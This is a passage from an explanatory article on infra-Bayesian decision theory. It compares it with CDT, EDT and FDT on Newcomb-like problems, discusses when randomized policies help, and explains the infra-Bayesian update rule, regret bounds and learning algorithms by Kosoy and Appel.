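Kosoy and Appel also handle a perfect predictor by marking some events with probability zero as possible, as if their probability were infinitely small. A contradiction in front of a full box then still carries an infinite reward, so the worst case has to avoid it. With this addition, the theory agrees with UDT on any single problem whose outcomes depend on the policy, provided that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. However, the hypotheses are no longer sets of ordinary environments, and keeping them that way was the reason for storing the policy in the state.

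### How the theories compare

The problems described so far distinguish the infra-Bayesian rule from both CDT and EDT. The table shows whether each theory recommends the best policy under ν.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Infra-Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | No | Yes | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | No | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box rule | No | Undefined | Yes |
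| Transparent boxes, full-box rule, perfect predictor | No | Undefined | No |
| Transparent boxes, full-box rule, noisy predictor | No | No | Yes, over many episodes |

CDT takes both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. EDT is undefined in two of the transparent versions because, as in the five-and-ten problem, it has to condition on an event with probability zero. With a perfect predictor and the full-box rule, for example, nobody takes both boxes after seeing a full one, so EDT cannot condition on doing so. Noise makes the conditional probability well defined, but an EDT agent that can see the million has no reason to leave the other $1,000.

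Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the best answer in all six cases, including the one where the infra-Bayesian rule fails. The infra-Bayesian rule approximates FDT's recommendations without relying on its contradictory suppositions. It uses only sets of distributions and a maximum, which a program can in principle compute.

### Whether the perfect version is a fair test

Critics see the failure as evidence that the method never explained Newcomb's problem. In an online exchange with Kosoy, one critic objected that the Nirvana trick assigns infinite utility to the inconsistent cases by hand, only so that the worst-case rule will ignore them. The critic argued that one could simply cross those cases out, and that infra-Bayesianism would then have contributed nothing to the solution. On this view, the transparent problem shows that the trick only ever returns what its user put in, so the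 agent one-boxes where it sees proof that it one-boxes and two-boxes where it sees proof that it two-boxes.

In the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, one reader suggested that an infra-Bayesian agent is just an EDT agent that gives no credence to wrong forecasts. Someone replied that this is right for Newcomb's problem but not for counterfactual mugging, where EDT refuses to pay. Another reader pointed out that the examples compare infra-Bayesianism with a Bayesian agent that uses CDT, and asked why one shouldn't combine Bayesian beliefs with UDT instead. Such an agent would solve all of the examples if someone gave it the map ν, but it would still need a way to learn the map.

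Kosoy's answer to the critic also centers on learning. She first noted that the newer form of the theory doesn't need the infinite reward, but she considered this a detail. She thinks Newcomb-like problems matter because they show where standard accounts of rational agents give silly answers. She considers CDT and EDT too simple to be the accounts worth testing, since both assume that the agent already knows how the world works. She thinks the theory should instead be compared with reinforcement learning, which can fail to reach the best reward when an agent plays a Newcomb-like game repeatedly. An ideal infra-Bayesian learner does reach it if the game is pseudocausal.

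This partly answers the charge that the theory contributes nothing. Someone who can see the whole table of policies and forecasts can cross out the inconsistent cases by hand. A learner needs a hypothesis that it can hold alongside others and test against what it observes, and the missing probability rules out the inconsistent cases within that hypothesis. But the critic is right that whoever writes the hypothesis has to supply the link between the policy and the forecast.

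Kosoy leaned towards the view that we should not expect an agent to succeed at problems that are not pseudocausal, but called the matter debatable. To succeed, the agent would have to stick to the best policy even after observing something its hypothesis rules out. A learner that makes such an observation should instead discard the hypothesis and act on the others it has. For example, an agent that is sure its box will always be empty, and then finds it full, can no longer rely on that hypothesis to choose its actions.

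She therefore proposed making pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair problem. Everyone in the debate needs some such definition, because one can always invent a problem that penalizes a particular way of deciding. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is a problem that rewards agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Doing badly on it doesn't show that an agent is irrational. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* adds that a fairness condition should exclude such contrived cases but otherwise be as general as possible. Kosoy draws the line at pseudocausality because learning can't be guaranteed beyond it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* identifies guarantees for agents in general environments as the main motivation for developing the theory.

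The critic replied that a good learning agent should still learn to solve such problems. Kosoy suspected that this is provably impossible, but she did not state or prove a theorem. Trial and error over whole policies would work in at least the simplest repeated version. An agent that resolved for one episode to one-box if it saw a full box would find the box full, and could compare the $1 million with the $1,000 it had been getting. Kosoy thinks such blind trial and error misses the point, because a good learner should exploit regularities in the world. But the example suggests that any impossibility theorem would have to exclude learners that experiment with policies.

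Kosoy later corrected part of her reply. In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a further development of the theory, pseudocausality is not quite the right condition, and an agent that repeatedly faces the perfect full-box rule would one-box. It would still depart from UDT in more complicated cases. Suppose the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent one-boxes. The physicalist agent might not, because it may regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as a different agent, whose behavior it cannot predict. What counts as a fair problem therefore depends on the details of the theory, which weakens the case for making any one standard of fairness part of the definition of rationality.

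Another difficulty with excluding these problems is that Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the full-box rule if the driver is a perfect judge of character. A motorist who would refuse to pay stays in the desert, never gets home, and so never does anything that a paying motorist would not do. Parfit's hitchhiker is therefore not pseudocausal, but it isn't contrived in the way the alphabet problem is, since the driver cares only about getting paid.

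A defender of the condition can answer that real drivers make mistakes, and that any chance of a mistake restores pseudocausality. But the theorem then guarantees good results only over many episodes. Suppose the motorist will be stranded once, and the driver picks up one non-payer in ten by mistake. If missing probability counts as the best outcome, which here is a free ride home, the agent values paying and refusing equally, so it has no reason under the theory to pay.

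## What is lost by leaving out coin flips

The infra-Bayesian treatment of predictors allows only deterministic policies, because a single action can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was for a definite action. The agent loses nothing from this restriction in an ordinary environment, but it can lose a lot when the environment responds to the agent's probabilities. How much it loses depends mostly on whether the predictor can foresee the agent's coin flips.

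### Why a coin is useless in an ordinary environment

Suppose an agent plays the vending machine for two turns and presses left with probability 0.7 each time. The left button yields a snack with probability 0.8 and the right button with probability 0.3. Before the first turn, the agent could randomly choose a button for the start, one for the turn after a snack, and one for the turn after nothing. It could then follow this list of three buttons, which is a deterministic policy. The list "always left" comes up with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and the other seven lists share the rest. Drawing early doesn't change the probability of any sequence of button presses and snacks.

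A stochastic policy therefore earns a weighted average of what the deterministic policies earn, so it cannot do better than the best of them. Here the randomizing agent expects 1.3 snacks over the two turns, while "always left" yields 1.6. According to *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, every standard environment with finitely many actions and observations has an optimal deterministic policy, even if the agent never stops acting, provided that later losses count for less.

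Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, puts the argument in a general form. Let V be the value of a policy, and let an agent follow policy δ₁ with probability *r* and δ₂ otherwise. A coin cannot help if V is *convex*, meaning that for all such mixtures

V(mixture) ≤ *r* · V(δ₁) + (1 − *r*) · V(δ₂)

Expected payoff meets this condition, with the two sides equal, as long as the agent's choice of policy does not affect the state of the world. The vending machine is an example, because the left button works equally well whether the agent planned to press it or pressed it because a coin came up heads. The condition fails when a predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. The agent can still draw its list at random in advance, but the list alone no longer determines its expected payoff, because the predictor may treat an agent that drew "always left" differently from one that was certain to play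 it.

### Death in Damascus

In *Death in Damascus*, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided to go to whichever city he predicts the man will be in. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, escaping is worth 10 and being caught is worth 0.

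Suppose the man stays with probability *p*, and Death knows *p* but not the result of the man's draw. Death makes a separate draw with the same probabilities. The man escapes if he stays while Death goes to Aleppo, or if he flees while Death goes to Damascus, so he expects

10 · *p*(1 − *p*) + 10 · (1 − *p*)*p* = 20*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 5 when *p* is 1/2 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. An even mixture of two policies that each earn 0 therefore earns 5, so V is not convex. With ten cities, a man who chose uniformly at random would expect 9, and every deterministic policy would still earn 0.

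If Death can foresee how the coin lands, every policy earns 0, so the man loses nothing by not flipping it. If Death foresees the result only with probability *c* and otherwise makes his own draw, the man expects (1 − *c*) · 20*p*(1 − *p*). At *c* = 0.8, the most he can expect is 1.

Many descriptions of predictors implicitly rule out a coin that the predictor can't foresee. Anyone who lets a fair coin of this kind decide between two acts limits every predictor to 50 percent accuracy. So in a problem where Death is right 90 percent of the time whatever the man does, the man has no such coin, and every policy earns 1.

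### Newcomb's problem and a predictor with a threshold

In Newcomb's problem, foreseeing the coin makes no difference to the average. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and the predictor draws its own forecast from *p*, the agent expects

*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

If the predictor foresees the coin, the agent gets $1,000,000 with probability *p* and $1,000 otherwise. This gives the same average payoff as when the coin is hidden, so always one-boxing is the best policy whether or not the agent can flip a coin. The individual results differ. At *p* = 1/2, an agent whose coin is hidden gets nothing a quarter of the time and $1,001,000 another quarter. The averages match because the payoff is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the forecast and one that depends only on the act, so how often forecast and act agree has no effect on the average. In Damascus, the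 payoff depends only on whether they agree.

If the predictor fills the box only when *p* exceeds 1/2, there is no best policy. Any agent above the threshold finds the box full and expects $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, so it can always do better by two-boxing slightly more often while keeping *p* above 1/2. At *p* = 0.51 it expects $1,000,490, and at *p* = 0.501 it expects $1,000,499. At exactly 1/2 the box is empty and it expects $500. Bell and colleagues prove that a best policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities, but this predictor's response jumps at 1/2.

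Deterministic policies avoid the difficulty. There are only two, and one-boxing is the better one. Compared with randomizing, it gives up less than $500 out of a million.

The gain from randomizing nearly vanishes if the predictor has to estimate *p*. Suppose it runs the agent's program three times, with fresh random draws, and fills the box if the agent takes one box in at least two of the runs. The box is then full with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is continuous in *p*, so a best policy exists. The best policy takes both boxes about once in 6,000 rounds and earns roughly eight cents more per round than always one-boxing.

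### A seller who knows her customer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the *Adversarial Offer*, a problem in which the ability to randomize has become a point of contention. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

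A buyer who takes either box expects 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Declining costs nothing, so it is the best deterministic policy, and EDT recommends it. CDT treats the contents as settled. If the buyer thinks the seller forecast "neither" with probability *p*₀, "box 1" with *p*₁ and "box 2" with *p*₂, then box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so the larger is at least 1/2. Buying the box with that probability seems to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, so the CDT buyer takes it.

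Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this expected loss into a certain one. On the day before the sale, after making her forecast, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer who knows he would buy a box expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He could have lost nothing by refusing to pay and then not buying a box.

The scheme depends on the buyer having no coin that the seller cannot foresee. Suppose he has one and buys each box with probability *q*, while the seller draws her forecast from the same probabilities. Each box then contains money with probability 1 − *q*, and the buyer expects

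2*q* × [3(1 − *q*) − 1] = 4*q* − 6*q*²

dollars. Buying one of the two boxes at random (*q* = 1/2) earns $0.50. Choosing evenly among box 1, box 2 and neither (*q* = 1/3) earns about $0.67, because a buyer who sometimes declines gets the seller to fill both boxes sometimes. This policy isn't ratifiable, since buying pays better than declining for anyone who follows it. Still, it is the best policy, and a buyer restricted to deterministic policies misses out on the whole $0.67.

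A defender of CDT might say that a rational buyer would randomize and so avoid the trap. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that ordinary CDT never gives the buyer a reason to randomize. He regards the contents of the boxes as fixed, so by the mixture argument, tossing a coin can do no better than choosing the better box. At most he is indifferent, and if he breaks ties alphabetically, he never randomizes. Adding one cent to box 1 may remove the tie.

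They also doubt that people can be random enough. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. The seller needs only a small edge over chance. If she predicts the buyer's choice correctly 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the other box. The CDT buyer still thinks some box is worth at least $1.05, but he loses 5.5 cents on average.

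Even a perfect coin may not save the buyer, because the seller might notice him tossing it. If she then empties both boxes, tossing the coin causes a loss, so CDT tells him to choose without it, which returns him to the original problem. Others can respond to a person visibly taking out a coin, even if one objects that this seller penalizes a way of deciding rather than a decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to consider such a response less realistic than predicting a deterministic choice.

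In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a different form of CDT, in which an option is acceptable only if it has the highest expected payoff at the moment of choice. As the buyer settles on box 1, he comes to think that the money is in box 2, and vice versa. Declining is also unstable, because it suggests that both boxes are full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes an expected profit and does better than someone who follows EDT. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is then better than buying, but he could also understand the view that there is no rational advice to give.

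Indecision therefore has the same effect as a coin, and the same weakness. An agent that ranks deterministic policies declines the seller's offer in every version, so it forgoes the profit from a hidden coin but cannot lose money to a seller.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a change to CDT that brings it close to infra-Bayesianism. The buyer could hold several probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then decline to buy either box. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because nothing in this version of the rule links the forecast to his policy.

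### A driver who forgets

A coin can be useful even if nobody is predicting anything. In the *absent-minded driver* problem, associated with the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver is on a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a bad neighbourhood, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he reaches a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

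He has only two deterministic policies. "Exit" takes him off at the first exit and earns 0, and "continue" earns 1. If he instead continues with probability *q* at each exit, he expects

4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*² = 4*q* − 3*q*²

which reaches 4/3 at *q* = 2/3. He has to toss a fresh coin at each exit. A single toss before the journey would only choose between 0 and 1, and no mixture of those averages more than 1. The mixture argument fails here because it lets an agent draw a separate action for each situation, and the driver cannot tell his two situations apart.

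In Death in Damascus, Death's forecast and the man's act are two draws from one policy, just as the driver's actions at the two exits are. In both problems, the best outcome requires the two draws to differ in a particular way, which a deterministic policy rules out because it always gives the same answer.

Icard argues that the driver's predicament is common, because every real agent has a limited memory. One of his examples is a motorist who will meet 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each sign there is a 10 percent chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket for not stopping costs 20. Stopping wears out the car, at a total cost of 1.1 to the power of the number of stops. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, for an expected cost of 27.1, but a motorist who can't remember what he did at earlier signs can't carry it out. Always stopping would cost him 28.1,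 and never stopping would cost him 71 on average. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 27.4, which closes most of the gap between always stopping and the best plan.

The effect is larger when an agent has to learn. In another of Icard's examples, a coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.9, both equally likely beforehand, and an agent with only two memory states has to keep guessing which. The best deterministic agent guesses 0.99 until it sees tails and then guesses 0.9 forever. It is right 68 percent of the time after 100 tosses, but either coin eventually lands tails, so after 500 tosses the agent does barely better than chance. A randomizing agent can return to guessing 0.99 with probability 0.03 whenever it sees heads, which keeps its accuracy at about 77 percent however long the run.

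Icard's argument is about memory, so it does not conflict with the view, now held by most researchers in the field, that random bits make no infeasible problem feasible in the usual sense of computing time. An agent that cannot store everything it sees can benefit from a coin even if it has unlimited time to plan and perfectly sensible beliefs. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it probably has this limitation. The policies in the infra-Bayesian model, however, take the whole sequence of observations as input. An absent-minded driver with such a policy would know which exit he had reached and would not need a coin to get home.

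### Putting the coin in the world

Defenders of deterministic policies have a good reply to much of this. A coin is a physical object, so it belongs in the model of the world, and the agent's policy can respond to how it lands. The policy-to-observation map ν already allows this. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the result of the toss in counterfactual mugging is an observation with probability 0.5, and the agent's policy prescribes an action for it.

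Suppose the man in Damascus sees a fair coin land before he chooses. He now has four deterministic policies: always stay, always flee, stay only on heads, and stay only on tails. If Death can read the man's program but cannot see the coin, then Death can only guess where a man who stays only on heads will be, and the man's expected payoff is 5. Adding the coin to the model therefore restores everything that was lost by excluding stochastic policies.

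The supra-POMDP handles this version without any change. Let being caught have a loss of 1 and escaping a loss of 0. If the stored policy prescribes different cities for heads and tails, Death chooses between the cities evenly. The expected losses for two of the man's policies are:

| Man's policy | Stored: always stay | Stored: always flee | Stored: stay only on heads | Stored: stay only on tails | Worst loss |
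|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Stay only on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For example, if the man stays only on heads and the stored policy is "always stay", Death waits in Damascus. On heads, the man stays and Death catches him. On tails, he flees, which contradicts the stored policy and removes that half of the probability. The worst case for each policy equals its true expected loss, so the agent uses the coin. Each stored policy still specifies a definite action for each coin outcome, so a single action can still show that the forecast was wrong.

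A coin in the world also helps with a problem that the worst-case rule creates even without a predictor. Suppose a hypothesis specifies only that one column of the vending machine is full and the other is empty. A deterministic agent gets no snack in the worst case, but an agent that chooses by a coin flip gets one half the time, whichever column is full. The mixture argument doesn't apply here because the worst of several averages is not a convex function of the policy. If the hypothesis includes a fair coin that is independent of the stock, a deterministic policy that presses left on heads and right on tails has the same guarantee. If the hypothesis doesn't specify how the coin and the stock are related, the guarantee disappears, because in the worst case the full column is always the one the agent doesn't choose.

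The forgetful driver can use a coin in the same way if it is tossed again at each exit and he responds only to the latest toss. With a fair coin, his expected payoff is 1.25, close to the maximum of 4/3. But the modeller has to limit his policy to the latest observation, because with the full history he would remember whether he had already passed an exit.

In each case the modeller must specify who or what can foresee the coin. If Death can, "stay only on heads" has a value of 0 under the map, and adding the coin achieves nothing. Choosing between the two maps means making a factual claim about Death, and allowing stochastic policies would not have avoided this. As Diffractor and Vanessa pointed out, a stochastic policy assumes that the agent has a private coin. Treating the coin as an observation makes that assumption explicit and lets the agent hold one hypothesis in which the coin is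 private and another in which it is not.

Whether a predictor can foresee a computer program's coin tosses often depends on where the program gets its random numbers. Many programs calculate them with a formula from a starting number, the seed. If the seed is stored with the program, the calculation is part of a deterministic policy, and a predictor with a copy can work out every toss. Numbers from a noisy physical device are harder to predict, but the seller who empties the boxes for anyone who tosses a coin only needs to know whether the program uses the device, which is visible in its code.

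Treating coins as observations also makes the search for the best policy harder. One toss doubles the number of situations the agent can face when it chooses, and ten tosses multiply it by 1,024. A single choice between two acts then has 2^1,024 deterministic policies, although only the probability of each act matters to a predictor who can't see the coin, and that probability can take just 1,025 values. With the threshold predictor, an agent with ten tosses at least has a best policy: one-box on 513 of the 1,024 sequences, which earns about $1,000,499. Aryal and colleagues' agent avoids listing every deterministic policy by comparing stochastic policies directly.

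## How such an agent updates and learns, and what has been built

An agent needs a description of the world to rank policies, and it has to learn one if it starts without it. An infra-Bayesian agent weighs hypotheses against its observations, as a Bayesian does, but its hypotheses may leave parts of the world unspecified. It therefore needs a different update rule and a different standard for judging how well it has learned.

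### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

An embedded learner cannot describe its whole world. It must compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, so every hypothesis must take less computation than the learner itself, but the world includes the learner. On AXRP, Kosoy compared this with the paradoxes of self-reference in logic. Learning theorists call a problem *realizable* if the learner's hypotheses include the truth. An embedded agent's problem is almost always non-realizable.

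A Bayesian who is wrong about one part of the world can end up wrong about another part that it could have understood. In a later interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy illustrates this with a sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a rule that the agent has considered, and the odd-numbered bits follow none of its hypotheses. Suppose that 60 percent of the even bits are ones, and that a third of the odd bits are ones, in a pattern too complex for the agent. The agent starts with even odds on two hypotheses:

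- A: each even bit is a one with probability 0.6, and each odd bit with probability 0.5.
- B: each even bit is a one with probability 0.5, and each odd bit with probability 0.3.

Hypothesis A is right about the even bits, but B fits the odd bits much better. If ones appear at exactly their true frequencies, the odds in favour of B after 1,000 bits of each kind are about 500 trillion to one. The agent is then practically certain that the even bits are fair coin tosses, and more data will only make it more certain.

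A set of distributions can express "each even bit is a one with probability 0.6, and the odd bits may be anything". This hypothesis is true, and the agent can use it without understanding the odd bits. Kosoy argues for such hypotheses because, if the real world is in the set, the agent can guarantee itself at least the reward of the set's worst member.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's movements and the objects it handles, but not the people in the house, whose behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them before. A hypothesis can give probabilities for the objects and only a range of possibilities for the people. The designer can also leave details out on purpose. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series on the theory, covers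 coarse models that merge many states of a decision process into one. An agent using such a model ignores the detailed dynamics but keeps a guarantee about its performance in the full process.

### Updating on an observation

The agent now needs a way to revise a set of distributions when it observes something. Aryal and colleagues state the infra-Bayesian rule in terms of rewards, so the worst member of a set is the one with the lowest value. Each member is a pair (λμ, *b*), called an *affine measure*. Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and *b* is a number called the offset. If *f* gives the reward of each history, the member's value is

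λ · (expected value of *f* under μ) + *b*

Before any observation, λ is 1 and *b* is 0. When the agent observes something, it takes three steps:

1. It restricts each member to the histories that agree with the observation, without scaling the remaining probability back up to 1.
2. It adds to each member's offset the expected reward from the histories that the observation has ruled out.
3. It subtracts one number from all the offsets and divides all the scales and offsets by another. It chooses these numbers so that a reward of 0 in every remaining history has a worst-case value of 0, and a reward of 1 in every remaining history has a worst-case value of 1.

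A variation on the vending machine example shows what the steps do. A light on the machine first turns green or red. If it turns green, the agent presses left or right. If it turns red, the buttons don't work, but the machine sometimes gives away a free snack. The agent knows that the machine is either an old model or a new one, but doesn't assign probabilities to the two.

| | Old model | New model |
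|---|---|---|
| Chance of a green light | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a snack after green and left | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a snack after green and right | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a snack after red | 0.2 | 1 |

Before the light comes on, the plan "left if green" is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 snacks under the old model and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 under the new one. The plan "right if green" is worth 0.3 and 0.96. The worst case is 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, so the agent plans to press left if the light is green.

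Then the light turns green. If the agent conditions each model separately in the ordinary way, the worst case is 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, so it drops its plan and presses right, even though the plan already allowed for a green light. The new model was never the main concern, because its customers nearly always get a free snack after red. Ordinary conditioning discards both that fact and the fact that a green light is five times as likely with the old model.

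Under the infra-Bayesian rule, restriction leaves the old model with a probability of 0.5 and the new one with 0.1. The offsets are the snacks expected after red: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the old model and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the new one. The next table compares three ways of updating, listing the old model's value first.

| Method | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning | 0.8 and 0.2, worst 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6, worst 0.4 | Right |
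| Restriction without the offset | 0.4 and 0.02, worst 0.02 | 0.2 and 0.06, worst 0.06 | Right |
| Restriction with the offset | 0.5 and 0.92, worst 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.96, worst 0.3 | Left |

The offset corrects for the excess influence that restriction alone would give the new model. Little of the model's probability remains after restriction, so all its values are small, and the worst-case rule uses the smallest value.

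A reward of 0 in every history after green has a worst-case value of 0.1, and a reward of 1 in every such history has a worst-case value of 0.6. To rescale these to 0 and 1, the agent subtracts 0.1 from each value and divides by 0.5, which gives left a value of 0.8 and right a value of 0.4. Rescaling can't change the order of the actions, because it subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number.

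The agent still prefers its original plan after the observation because a member's restricted part and its offset add up to the value the whole plan had beforehand. Comparing two actions after the observation is therefore the same as comparing two complete plans that differ only at that point. To calculate the offset, the agent must know the reward function and what it would have done after the other observations. A Bayesian needs neither to update. If the set has only one member, rescaling removes the offset and the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

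If the agent holds several hypotheses with prior weights, it multiplies each weight by the number it divided by, which is 0.5 here. This number measures how much the agent's actions can still matter under that hypothesis. If they can no longer matter at all, the hypothesis gets a weight of zero.

The rule also explains why the agent pays in counterfactual mugging after it has lost the toss. Contradictions count as the best payoff, $10,000. After tails, the offset is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if the stored policy is "pay" and nothing if it is "refuse". The values before rescaling are:

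| Agent's action | Stored: pay | Stored: refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 | Contradiction, $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $5,000 plus a contradiction, $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

With ordinary conditioning and no offset, the worst case would be −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent would refuse.

Kosoy told AXRP that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule, which they expressed as an ordering of policies. She and Appel restated it in terms of affine measures and combined it with the theory of reinforcement learning.

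### Regret and learnability

A consistent update rule does not ensure that an agent learns anything useful. The usual test is *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns and what it would have earned by some standard of good play. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the standard is the best policy for the true environment. A set-valued hypothesis does not determine a best policy for the true environment, so Appel and Kosoy use the best reward that the hypothesis guarantees. For a hypothesis M and T rounds,

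regret = max over worlds consistent with M of [ T × (best worst-case reward per round under M) − expected total reward ]

A world is consistent with M if, in every round, it draws the outcome from a distribution that M allows. It may switch distributions between rounds, and the switches may depend on what the agent has done so far.

This is a modest standard. Suppose that, under M, the left button yields a snack with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the right button with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The best guarantee is 0.4 snacks per round, or 400 in 1,000 rounds on average. An agent that always presses right has no regret against M, even if left yields 0.7 and right only 0.4, so that the agent misses 300 snacks on average. The standard is higher only if the agent's class of hypotheses also includes a more informative one that is true, such as "left always yields at least 0.6".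 An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, nearly as much as the highest guarantee of any true hypothesis in the class.

Appel and Kosoy don't compare the learner with the best policy in hindsight, which is the usual standard when the environment may be hostile. They explain that earlier researchers had found a family of problems in which regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

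A class of hypotheses is *learnable* in their sense if some algorithm keeps the total regret after T rounds below a constant times T^*p*, for some *p* less than 1, against every hypothesis in the class. The average regret per round then shrinks toward zero. For example, if regret grows as the square root of T, a total of 100 after 10,000 rounds becomes 1,000 after a million, and the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

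*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this to an agent that repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a perfect predictor. If the agent's hypothesis class includes the supra-POMDP for the problem, the agent can have low regret only if it converges to one-boxing. If the loss is 1 for each round of two-boxing and 0 for each round of one-boxing, the agent's regret against that hypothesis is the number of rounds in which it two-boxed. A regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds means it one-boxed 99 percent of the time.

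The same argument applies to XOR blackmail, but it takes many more rounds to rule out always paying. On a scale where the termites' damage is 1, paying costs only 0.00099 more per round than refusing. A regret equal to the square root of T after T rounds would therefore allow an agent to pay every time for about the first million rounds.

In general, the guarantee covers problems that satisfy pseudocausality. It also assumes that the hypothesis class contains the right hypothesis and that the learner achieves low regret, so it has to be paired with a low-regret algorithm.

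### Algorithms with proven bounds

Kosoy (2024) proved some of the first bounds of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. In a *multi-armed bandit*, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, with no states to track. Kosoy gave each arm an unknown set of distributions instead of one, and let an adversary pick from the set in every round. Appel and Kosoy then extended the theory to any repeated decision. For the hypotheses in Kosoy's thesis, they improved the regret bound from quadratic to linear in the number of dimensions of the class.

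Their learner makes its forecasts with a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the market odds are the learner's forecast. A bettor bets against the odds only when the forecast falls outside the set that its hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept violating a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep making money and would eventually own more than all the wealth there is. Since that is impossible, the violations must be limited. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total violation stays below

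ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.01) ≈ 12.2

with probability 99 percent, however long the learner runs. (The violation in each round is a squared distance between the forecast and the allowed set, on a scale from 0 to 1.) In the example of the bits, a hypothesis that leaves the odd bits open never loses wealth because of them.

A forecast can be consistent with every true hypothesis and still mislead the learner. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but the learner overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

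The learner then chooses a decision, possibly at random. It looks for probabilities that keep regret low under every hypothesis close to its forecast. Hypotheses further from the forecast matter less, because the outcome is likely to reveal whether they are true. Appel and Kosoy define a quantity that measures how hard it is to keep regret low in this way for a given class of hypotheses. They show that a class is unlearnable if this quantity shrinks too slowly as forecasts improve, and learnable if it shrinks fast enough and the forecasts can be made accurate.

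They also cover tasks with several steps. In their version of a Markov decision process, a hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each state and action. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their bound on regret grows as

H · √(S³ · A · T)

apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound is 10 times as large and the earlier one would be about 22 times as large. However, the new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any fast algorithm can match it. A fast algorithm already exists for learners that can see which move their opponent made, but an agent in the physical world can rarely see which of the allowed distributions it has just faced.

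The bound for several steps assumes that the world responds only to states and actions, so it does not cover predictors. The general theory could cover them, because a "decision" may be a policy for a whole episode and a hypothesis may assign any outcomes to that policy. The policy-to-observation map ν has this form. But the learner would then have to compare every policy in every round, and there are usually far too many for that.

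Other recent work uses set-valued hypotheses for prediction alone. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a learner that may offer several answers at once. The learner is right if one of its answers is correct and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Kosoy shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is either constant or proportional to √N or N, depending on the class of hypotheses. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) includes a method for hypotheses that allow several answers, with a limit on the number of mistakes at every point in the sequence. These results don't cover how to act when someone else is predicting the learner, because the learners only make predictions.

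### The first implementation

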